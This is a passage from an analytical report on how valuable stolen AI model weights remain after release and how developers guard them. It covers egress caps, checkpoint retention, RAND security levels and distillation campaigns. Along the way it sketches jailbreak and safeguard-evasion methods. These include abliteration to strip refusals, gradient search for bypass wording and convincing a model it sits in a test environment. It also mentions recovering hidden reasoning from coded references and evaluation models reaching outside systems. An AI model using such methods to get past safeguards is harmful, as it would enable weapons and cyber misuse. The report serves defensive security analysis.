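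### Unfinished, unreliable or soon overtaken

An unreleased model is not always worth more to a thief. A thief who takes it at the end of the main training run gets a model without post-training, and may lack the skill to do that training. Nearly all the test results in the Mythos Preview system card come from the final version, so an earlier checkpoint might perform worse than they suggest.

In the formula, missing training worth *m* months of progress reduces the value of the early theft from (*L* + *w*)² to (*L* + *w* − *m*)². In the example, one month of missing progress lowers the advantage of early theft from a factor of about three to 2.25, and three months remove it. A well-staffed thief could do the missing training itself, with some delay. Early versions are also not always weaker, since an early version of Anthropic's Model 3 was better at AI research than the one it released.

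The stolen model may also be unreliable. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, July 2026) warned that models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. How much this harms a thief depends on how easy the results are to check. Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and published it in July, and anyone can check it by running it for a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. A claimed speed-up of an attack on AES, a widely used cipher, is much harder to check, and a thief without good cryptographers might waste months on a false result.

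Unreliability is a smaller problem in ordinary hacking. Many of the flaws Anthropic reported make a program misuse its memory, which existing tools can detect automatically. When Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them were real. An attacker can also usually test an exploit on a copy of the target.

The strongest objection is that a stolen model may soon lose its lead. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to judge its claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relayed sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Axios reported on 8 June that some open-source models were already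 finding bugs at a similar level.

If Axios is right, the lead in finding bugs lasted at most 104 days from when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. That is about three and a half months, half the seven months in the worked example. Under the steady-progress formula, a lead half as long is worth a quarter as much.

The evidence for a longer lead is about exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and its comparison of 181 exploits with two is between Mythos Preview and an older Anthropic model, so it does not show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of competitors' models. Anthropic also cited outside testers. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and the security company XBOW called it a significant step up over all existing models on its test of web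 attacks. Anthropic accepted that models already on general sale could find many flaws, but said they could not exploit them as effectively. It expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon.

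## What stolen weights add once a model is on sale

Once a model is on sale, the value of its stolen weights depends on whom the developer refuses to serve, which abilities it doesn't sell, and how much a rival can learn from the model's answers alone. A thief who copies the weights on release day still gets a better model than the free alternatives, but by then could also buy access to it. The argument for relaxing weight security after launch rests on three partly true claims, that anyone can buy access, that rival developers can train their own models on the answers, and that an open-weight model of similar ability usually follows within months. If all three were fully true, the weights would add little to what customers already have, and the developer's security staff would do better to protect the next model.

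### Buying access instead

Anthropic does not serve users in China, Russia or Iran, and it can demand proof of identity from accounts that appear to operate there. People get around these restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and then resell the access.

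State hackers and criminals have also used Claude in this period, without needing its weights. One group, whose methods match those of the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used Claude to run phishing campaigns, sort stolen data and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters carried out attacks for about three weeks with a stolen API key.

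But Anthropic caught both, closed their accounts, shared what it knew with the authorities and published the names of the Russian group's malware. It could also identify more than 20 organisations that the group was targeting, because the group had planned its operations with Claude. A developer has no record of what someone does with a stolen copy on private computers.

| | Access through the API | Possession of the weights |
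|---|---|---|
| Use | Tasks the developer permits, while the account lasts | Any task, for as long as the thief keeps a copy |
| Scale and cost | A price per token and no hardware to buy, but limits on each account | At least twenty specialised chips for a very large model, then a low cost per token |
| Removing safeguards | Only by tricking the model and its filters, and the developer can repair the weakness | The filters are absent, and the thief can train away the refusals permanently |
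| Monitoring by the developer | The developer can record and review requests | None |
| Retraining | At most whatever customisation the developer sells | Unlimited |
| Cutting off access | Possible at any time | Impossible |
| Study of the model's internals | Answers, often with only a summary of the reasoning | Every weight, every intermediate calculation and the full reasoning |

The API is cheaper than running stolen weights for small jobs. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so a question may cost a few cents, whereas a thief needs the same twenty chips for one question as for a million. At high volume, running stolen weights is cheaper. A billion output tokens a day would cost $50,000 at Fable 5's price, or about $18 million a year, whereas RAND's 2024 estimate for running a model implies less than $5,000 a day. RAND's figure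 predates Fable 5, which may be more expensive to run, so the real saving could be well below tenfold.

Open-weight models show that outsiders who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, altered so that it no longer refuses requests (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word. The usual method is to find the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and edit it out of the weights, which takes far less computing power than training.

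Customers can sometimes get forbidden answers without the weights. Mindgard's researchers took about a week to get Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to explain how to make chemical weapons. They manipulated its instructions and persuaded it that it was in a secure test environment. A developer that runs its own model can look for such tricks and block them, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's computers.

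A developer can also withdraw API access altogether. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored them. But cutting off a customer does not undo what the customer has already built. A consultant whom Anthropic linked to Mali's intelligence service used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

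Stolen weights also make it easier to attack the public version of a model. A thief can use them to calculate how each small change to a request would alter the answer, and use a program to search for wording that gets past the model's refusals. The public version has the same weights, so the wording would probably work there too, unless the developer's separate filters caught it. A customer without the weights has to search by trial and error, and each failed attempt may attract the developer's attention.

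### Abilities that stay off the market

The generally available version of a model can lack some of the model's abilities, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did this again in September, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, both with "identical model weights".

When Fable 5 launched, any request that its filters linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests.

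Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such substitution, and that in those sessions it performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. So most customers who buy access get the whole model. Customers who want to write attack programs get much less. In Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to trick the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks.

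Some of the withheld ability has since become more widely available. Fable 5.1 allows every customer to search source code for vulnerabilities. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest fixes for a person to review, but doesn't let them give the model arbitrary instructions. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to certain American organisations at its release, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

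Someone might reach the withheld abilities by getting past the filters instead of stealing the weights. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on almost any forbidden request) for Fable 5 and found none, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks such tricks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

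Anthropic also limited Fable 5's usefulness for building frontier models, including work on training systems and AI chip design, saying that recent models can speed up their own development. At first, users could not see when this safeguard was active. Anthropic later changed it so that these requests go to an Opus model, as cyber requests do. A competitor with stolen weights would therefore get Fable 5's full help in building a competing model, which paying customers don't get.

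OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra also refuses advanced cyber requests. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Unlike Fable's filters, this caution is part of the weights, so a thief would have to train it away.

The pre-deployment window therefore continues after release for the withheld abilities. The blogger at rud.is disagrees, arguing that equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, are already freely available. That would mean other developers have ended the window for Anthropic. But the blogger offers this as a personal opinion and cites no comparison, so it is weak evidence about the skills Anthropic withholds.

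### Learning from the answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. The rival sends the model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to distill another company's model, usually through fraudulent accounts.

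Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. They added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its final answer. They saved the text, converted it into training examples and trained Qwen models on them. The reasoning makes the answers more valuable for training because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result.

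Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to these operators. At its peak, the campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. Anthropic's figures for five Chinese companies are below, with daily averages calculated from them.

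| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

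Anthropic expressed high confidence in linking the campaigns to particular developers, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind its attributions. The Next Web noted that a US intelligence advisory had named six Chinese firms and that Beijing rejected the claims. The counts also include more than training examples. Much of Zhipu's traffic, for example, used Claude to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected.

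Even a small fraction of the Alibaba total could matter. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and substantially improves the copying model in a high-risk area. The Alibaba total of 151 million exchanges is about 15,000 times that number, though the two are not directly comparable because a transcript can contain several exchanges.

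Collecting a model's answers is also cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. If each answer averaged a thousand tokens, Alibaba's operators collected 151 billion tokens, which would cost about $7.5 million at Fable 5's output price. This is only a rough estimate, because they used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 instead, also had to pay for input, and may have run some of the accounts on stolen payment details. GPT-4 reportedly cost about ten times as much to train.

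Distillation yields an imperfect copy because the new model learns only from the tasks it sees. Its developer must also build a base model and pay for the additional training. A thief with the weights has the original model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. But the difference is smaller than it seems. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can give a model dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model also lacks Claude's safeguards.

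Anthropic's defences make the copy worse. By default, Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. A smaller model also shortens and rewords some of the text that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber skills, but the results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust".

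Attackers have found ways around some of the protections that hide a model's reasoning. When Claude hides its reasoning, it returns a coded reference that lets Anthropic's system find the full text later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude, in new sessions, to turn them back into the original reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't need these tricks, because the model would print its reasoning in full.

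All the distillation campaigns targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. The White House has claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable, but according to Anthropic's report, Moonshot's relayed traffic went mostly to Opus. So far, distillation has been a poor substitute for stealing the weights when filters or invitation-only access restrict a model's abilities.

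### How soon free models catch up

A thief can expect stolen weights to stay valuable only until an equally capable open-weight model is released. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot is describing its own product, but if the claim is accurate, weights lose their value at different times for different tasks, and a thief interested in ordinary software work has less reason to steal Fable 5 than one interested in cyberattacks.

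If Anthropic's account is correct, open-weight models also owe some of their progress to distillation. Several of the companies it accuses of distilling Claude publish their models' weights, so Claude's outputs can help improve models that anyone may download. Better defences against distillation could therefore make open-weight models catch up more slowly, which would make stolen weights more valuable. Under the steady-progress formula, weights stolen on release day are worth three times as much if open-weight models lag by seven months instead of four.

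In the August risk report that rud.is summarised, Anthropic expected the incentive to steal weights to rise as identity checks, distillation defences and limits on private use make it harder to extract a model's abilities in other ways.

### More copies in more places

A model on sale runs on many more computers than one in testing. TechSpot noted that Fable 5.1 was available through Anthropic's API, desktop app and cloud platforms. The desktop app sends requests to a data centre and does not contain the weights, but every data centre that serves customers needs at least one copy of them. Anthropic's August report warned that new data centres come online with different providers whose security is at different stages of development.

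Encryption protects a model less once it is in use. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, so a stolen disk or storage account is useless without the key. But servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so each server added to handle customers' requests is another place where a thief with deep enough access could find a readable copy. Public access also lets strangers send input to the software that runs the model, and a flaw in that software could give them a way in.

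Customer traffic makes egress limits harder to set, because the developer can't set the total limit below what its customers need. Suppose a developer sends customers a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes a token, that is four terabytes, twice the size of the trillion-weight model described earlier. A thief who could hide the weights in 1% of that traffic would have them out in 50 days.

The developer can set a separate limit on outbound traffic for each site. If the traffic is spread evenly over 50 sites, each one sends out 80 gigabytes a day, and a thief using 1% of a single site's traffic would need 2,500 days, or almost seven years, to copy the weights. This works only if every site enforces its limit, because a thief could take the weights from a single careless provider.

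The traffic also makes suspicious behaviour harder to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through third-party platforms, to look for patterns across many requests. These records help against account abuse but are much less useful against someone who copies the weights from a server without sending any requests.

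Release therefore makes withheld abilities easier to steal. Mythos 5.1's weights were needed only on the computers used for training, testing and internal work until launch, when the same weights also had to be at every site that served Fable 5.1 to the public. Still, only vetted users could use the abilities behind the filters.

### Insiders at the cloud companies

Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop or invest in AI. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Claude's weights can be no safer than these companies make them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. The post argued that such a team at a cloud provider, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access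 to the machines that hold the weights. It concluded that Anthropic probably could not withstand such an attack and was therefore in breach of its policy.

Much of the dispute was about the word "insider". The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. If this definition covered the cloud companies' staff and executives, Anthropic had not promised to stop them. The critic thought this reading would exclude many people whom most readers would consider outsiders.

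Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for particular providers. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not explain why the policy's wording was different. On that understanding, Anthropic had promised to stop a data-centre worker who had physical access to the machines but no authorisation to use the weights, and the employee believed that it could. The employee also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

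The clarification did not resolve the critic's main objection, because it meant that Anthropic again had to withstand attacks by most cloud staff, and it was unclear whether it could. A participant in the discussion pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, specialised hardware designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group examined Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have long been defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks.

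Neither side has enough public evidence to settle the matter. Nitro is good evidence that a lone Amazon employee with a login couldn't steal the weights, but weaker evidence that a skilled team able to take a server apart couldn't, and it isn't evidence of how Anthropic's other providers protect their servers. A theft with executive backing also seems unlikely, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose many others. Even one participant who took the threat seriously guessed there was only about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But spies or criminals who had recruited someone at a cloud company would not be put off by the damage to its reputation.

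A developer that trains on rented computers has the same problem before release. Selling the model adds to it, because more sites and more of the providers' staff become involved.

### Which thieves still want the weights

States have the strongest reasons to steal a model that is already on sale. They can supply the computers to run it. The Russian group revealed its targets to a foreign company, which a state with a private copy could avoid. A private copy would also give states the offensive cyber abilities that Fable 5.1's filters block, and nobody could switch it off in a crisis. An intelligence service that only wants help with phishing and malware can keep opening fraudulent accounts, but it has good reason not to use them against its most important targets.

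Most criminals have little use for stolen weights. The ShinyHunters case shows how much they can do with a stolen key to an ordinary model, and an abliterated open-weight model gives them a private tool without a break-in. A very large stolen model also needs more hardware than most of them could run unnoticed. The exceptions are major groups that want withheld abilities, or that would steal the file to sell it or demand a ransom from the developer. A thief who wants a ransom does not need to run the model.

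Rival developers fall between the two. Distillation already gives them many of the gains in coding and reasoning, and it is far easier than breaking into a data centre. They would still gain more from the weights, which would reveal the architecture and the full reasoning and provide the help with AI development that Fable 5's safeguards limit. Selling a stolen model openly would risk discovery, but a company could use one internally to produce training data for its own model. Account bans would not interrupt that work, and the resulting model might be hard to tell apart from one distilled through the API.

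## How checkpoints multiply during training and testing

Once a model is on sale, copies of the same finished file sit in many data centres. Before release, the developer stores the weights at fewer sites but in more versions, because engineers, researchers and testers need different ones. A thief may need only one of them, so a single poorly guarded copy can defeat the protection on all the others.

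### Why copies accumulate

The earliest copies are the checkpoints that the training software saves in case chips fail. Saving too often wastes computing time on writing files, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose a save takes *s* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average, and the software saves every *T* minutes. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is about

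*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The total time a training run loses to saving checkpoints and redoing work after failures is smallest when the interval between saves is *T* = √(2*sM*), where *s* is the time each save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and a 60-day run would produce about 4,500 saves.

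Each save contains the weights and a record of recent adjustments to them, which the optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, needs to resume properly. A common type of optimiser keeps two extra numbers for every weight. At four bytes per number, a save of a trillion-weight model takes 12 terabytes, six times the 2 terabytes needed to run the model. Keeping all 4,500 saves would take 54 petabytes (54,000 terabytes), so engineers normally keep the latest few and a selection for later study. Keeping one a day would leave 60 saves.

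Researchers make more copies when they try new training methods. They start from a checkpoint and train a separate version, called a branch, while the main run continues. If ten teams each try three settings, they create thirty new models. In its 2024 guidance for SL2, RAND accepted that researchers might copy weights to separate servers without anyone keeping track, and asked developers to either block copies that broke the security rules or search for them regularly.

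Post-training adds versions for different users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sorts the company's models into categories. Its commercial models ran on its own service and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests related to national security, ran on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret work, where Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. Anthropic also had models that it or its customers had trained further for particular jobs, small models that detect misuse, and internal models that wrote training data or rated answers. At the time, none of the internal models was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best commercial model. By August, the internal Model 2 was more capable than any model Anthropic sold.

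Testers and safety researchers need versions of a model without safeguards. Anthropic assessed one such version of Opus 4.6, with reduced refusals, separately from the standard model. A thief who steals a version like this doesn't have to train away refusals, but that training takes few resources, so the theft is only slightly worse than stealing an ordinary copy. A bigger problem is that these versions run on evaluation machines, and in 2026 models at both Anthropic and OpenAI reached outside systems from such machines.

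Engineers who run the model for staff also make compressed versions, which are cheaper to run and may be slightly less accurate. Every group of chips that serves the model holds its own copy in memory. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs twenty chips, 10,000 chips would hold 500 copies.

| Copy | Who needs it | Usual location | Size for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save for restarting | Engineers who run the training | Storage attached to the training cluster | About 12 terabytes |
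| Research branch | Researchers trying new methods | Research clusters | 2 terabytes, or up to 12 while still training |
| Post-training variant | Teams that build products and internal tools | Central storage and the machines that run it | 2 terabytes |
| Unsafeguarded version | Testers and safety researchers | Evaluation machines | 2 terabytes |
| Compressed version | Engineers who serve the model | Machines that answer staff and, later, customers | Less than 2 terabytes |

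The risk of theft depends more on how many separately guarded places hold the weights than on how many copies exist. A thief who can read one machine in a cluster can probably read the others, and gains nothing from duplicates, so 500 copies are not 500 times as dangerous as one. Suppose a developer keeps the weights in five separately guarded places, each with an independent 1% chance of theft during the window. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one of the five is a neglected research server with a 10% chance, the total rises to 13.5%. Making the other four perfectly safe would only lower it to 10%, while bringing the neglected server up to their standard would lower it to 4.9%. RAND likewise warned that thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected.

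### How long the weights take to leave

A byte is eight bits, so 2 terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. Sending them out over a network takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second.

| Cap on outgoing data, per second | Weights only (2 terabytes) | Full training save (12 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 27 hours |
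| 100 megabits | 1.9 days | 11 days |
| 10 megabits | 18.5 days | 111 days |
| 4.4 megabits | 42 days | 252 days |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 3 years |

A thief who only wants to run the model can ignore the optimiser's records, so a developer should set its transfer-speed cap according to the size of the weights alone, which is 2 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited release. Copying 2 terabytes would take that long at a cap of about 4.4 megabits per second.

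A cap at that level is still too high, because a thief who finishes copying on day 42 would keep a lead over open-weight models. If those models take four months to catch up, the transfer has to last about 164 days, which requires a cap of 1.1 megabits per second. Compression can shorten a transfer, so RAND advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. That lowers the cap to about 0.11 megabits per second.

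The cap also has to apply to all routes together. If three stores each held the model and each allowed 4.4 megabits per second, someone with access to all three could assemble a copy in 14 days.

RAND suggested even stricter limits for SL4, where hardware such as low-capacity cables should hold the total output of every protected site to a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5% a year. For a 2-terabyte model this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25,000 bits per second. Sending out a complete copy would take twenty years, and a copy a tenth of the size would take two. RAND called for more research on where to set the threshold.

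For researchers at SL3, RAND gave the example of a monthly quota of one gigabyte each, for no more than 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need almost 17 years to take out a tenth of a model with 2 terabytes of weights, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only four months. The accounts' combined quota is also 30% of the weights' size per year, although RAND suggested in the same passage that total output should stay below 1%. Both figures are only examples, but a developer that adopted the quota would have to reduce it or give it to far fewer people to meet the 1% limit.

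Caps hinder staff little if they only exchange text with the model. At four bytes per token, 4.4 megabits per second allows about 12 billion tokens a day. RAND's cap of 5% a year allows only about 68 million a day, or 68,000 for each of a thousand employees. A coding agent can produce more than 68,000 tokens in an afternoon. A developer could run the agents and the code they work on inside the protected network, so that most of the traffic never crosses its boundary. Some researchers also need to record the model's internal calculations, which take up far more space than its answers, so they would have to analyze them there too.

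The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group where people need only text from the model, and the second where researchers need to move large files in and out every day. It doesn't account for attacks that bypass the network, such as removing a disk.

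Anthropic reports using egress limits but does not give a speed. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Mythos Preview in April, claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Even a loose cap can do this if someone is watching the traffic. A transfer at 10 megabits per second gives security staff more than two weeks to notice it, though a slow transfer is also easier to mistake for ordinary work.

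### One store and a second approval

RAND's main recommendation on copies is to keep them in a few central, monitored places. At SL3 these can include one copy for training, one for research and one for serving users, but employees can't make more at will. The machines that hold the weights are used for nothing else and aren't shared with other organisations, which rules out much ordinary cloud rental. RAND also doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the isolation that SL4 requires.

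Researchers then have to work on the weights without holding them. RAND proposed three ways to do this, and each restricts research differently:

- The security team approves a few functions that use the weights and return only limited results. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), one function could run the researcher's inputs through the model and return the results of its final layer, and another could work backwards from the researcher's corrections. An experiment that needs anything else has to wait for new code and a security review.
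- Researchers run any code they like on a protected server, with a tight cap on what comes out. They get more freedom but have to ration their results.
- Researchers work without restrictions in an isolated room, on computers with no network connection and no usable ports. They can't bring in a phone or a memory stick, and the arrangement is expensive to provide for many people.

RAND acknowledged that many existing research tools fit none of these arrangements because they give the user the full weights. These include popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). A developer that enforced the rule strictly would have to rewrite some of its safety researchers' tools or move that research into the isolated room.

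RAND's example for SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output cap, 50 to work in the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. Some of the experts argued that weights are not secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

A second approver protects against a single dishonest employee or a single stolen login. RAND wanted several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve every new copy of the full weights. It also wanted two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At SL4, it wanted at least 24 hours between proposing and making a change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay would prevent an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.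 It would also prevent engineers from repairing a fault in that code the same evening.

Emergency access to encryption keys can defeat these protections. Experts told RAND that even at organisations with several layers of protection, a few people in operations or legal departments may hold every key for emergencies or legal compliance. RAND warned that some of these people know less about technology and are easier to attack. At SL5, it recommended having no way to recover a lost key. This removes the spare keys, but losing a key can make the developer's own copy permanently unreadable.

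Anthropic reported several controls of these kinds in April. The company requires a second approver and uses software that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its protected area. Staff with special privileges must log in again every hour, and the network rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even when the login is valid. Anthropic had published the same list of ten controls in its February report on Opus 4.6, a much weaker model. The list covers only its most notable controls, and Anthropic redacted some details about the second approver, so it may have tightened security without saying so.

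Anthropic also disclosed finding errors in its security and other processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think they posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable ones.

A developer can also add a decoy. RAND suggested placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, so that any access sets off an alarm. This doesn't burden researchers, though many experts believed that decoys do not work.

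### Deleting copies that nobody uses

Little's law applies to checkpoints as well as to unreleased models, so a developer that keeps each checkpoint for less time has fewer in storage. If researchers create five branches a week and the developer keeps each for six months, it has 130 branches at any time. If it deletes them after four weeks, it has 20, and researchers can still run the same number of experiments.

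Deleting checkpoints can hinder later research. When a finished model behaves badly, researchers can use old checkpoints to find when the behaviour first appeared, and other researchers may want to repeat an experiment months later. A developer can limit this problem by keeping a few checkpoints from each run in offline storage, along with the code and settings needed to recreate a branch. Recreating a small branch may take a few days, but a full training run would take months and a great deal of money.

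Unsafeguarded versions are the easiest to delete on a short schedule, because they are usually not needed after the tests. A developer could set a deletion date when creating each version and require someone to justify any extension. Neither of Anthropic's published lists includes a retention period for any kind of checkpoint.

Short retention periods don't protect the newest checkpoint, which is usually the one that thieves most want and that staff use every day. They help more with forgotten copies, like the one on the neglected server in the earlier calculation. Some old checkpoints are still valuable, such as the early version of Anthropic's Model 3.

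A developer can delete every copy of a checkpoint only if it knows where they all are. Encryption makes deletion easier, because destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. Destroying the key has no effect on a copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

### Encryption and hardware that keeps the weights inside

RAND included encryption of stored weights even at SL1. At SL2 it recommended stronger encryption, with the keys in a separate system that people can open only after proving their identity. Encryption in storage, which OpenAI now uses for Astra's checkpoints, takes researchers very little effort, since computers can encrypt and decrypt files automatically. But it doesn't protect the weights on a machine that is running the model.

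Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model is running. A protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, holds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model, and the rest of the machine cannot read what is inside. RAND set three conditions for this to protect weights properly: the chip must resist physical attacks, the key must never leave the protected part, and the protected part must run only approved code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. In 2024 the versions available for AI chips failed the first condition, and RAND judged the technology not yet ready for general use, although the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

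The third condition is what burdens researchers, because someone has to check and approve every change to the code, and a researcher may want to change it many times a day. This is tolerable when serving a finished model, since the serving code changes less often. It is much harder during post-training, when both the weights and the code keep changing.

A secure weight module, as RAND described it, would go further. It is a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and can run the model or fine-tune it within set limits, but has no function that outputs the weights. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already keep their most important secret keys in similar devices. Those keys are tiny, though, while the weights of a large model fill at least twenty chips that have to exchange data quickly. RAND knew of no working version in 2024.

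Such a module would suit internal deployment and public release better than training, because researchers could not inspect the weights or freely change how the model learns. RAND therefore expected developers at SL5 to do their training, and at least some of their research, on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave it, and several people would have to approve each transfer. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take 40 months. The developer would then move the finished weights into the modules, and this transfer would be exempt from the monthly limit. Researchers on the isolated network would have no internet access and would have to wait for approval to take out anything beyond their own notes, and perhaps even the notes.

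The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranked confidential computing as the field's fourth most important priority and a tamper-proof weight module as its eighth. Both were still listed as work to be done, which suggests that the industry had made limited progress since 2024. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which tests AI developers' security, but the commercial interests they disclosed relate to testing, auditing, standards and public investment rather than to secure hardware.

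The agenda estimated that AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, while SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. In 2024, RAND had also suggested five years for the most advanced measures, so the estimate had not shortened two years later. The two estimates are not independent, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. Even a year is several times longer than the one to four months that recent models have spent unreleased. A developer that starts this work only when it has a checkpoint worth stealing will release the model long before the protection is ready.

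## Use inside the company by staff and AI agents

Most people who use an unreleased model never touch the file that holds its weights, which storage rules and egress limits protect. They send the model questions or run it as an agent, a program in which the model carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. This use starts weeks or months before release, and it can give a thief ways in that don't exist when the weights are only stored.

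### Why developers use a model before selling it

Benchmarks test only part of what a model does. Developers also need to try it on long tasks in a real company, with half-finished code and vague instructions, because these expose faults that benchmarks miss. While the model is secret, the developer's own staff are nearly the only people who can do this. They also want to use it for their own work, because it is often better than anything they could buy.

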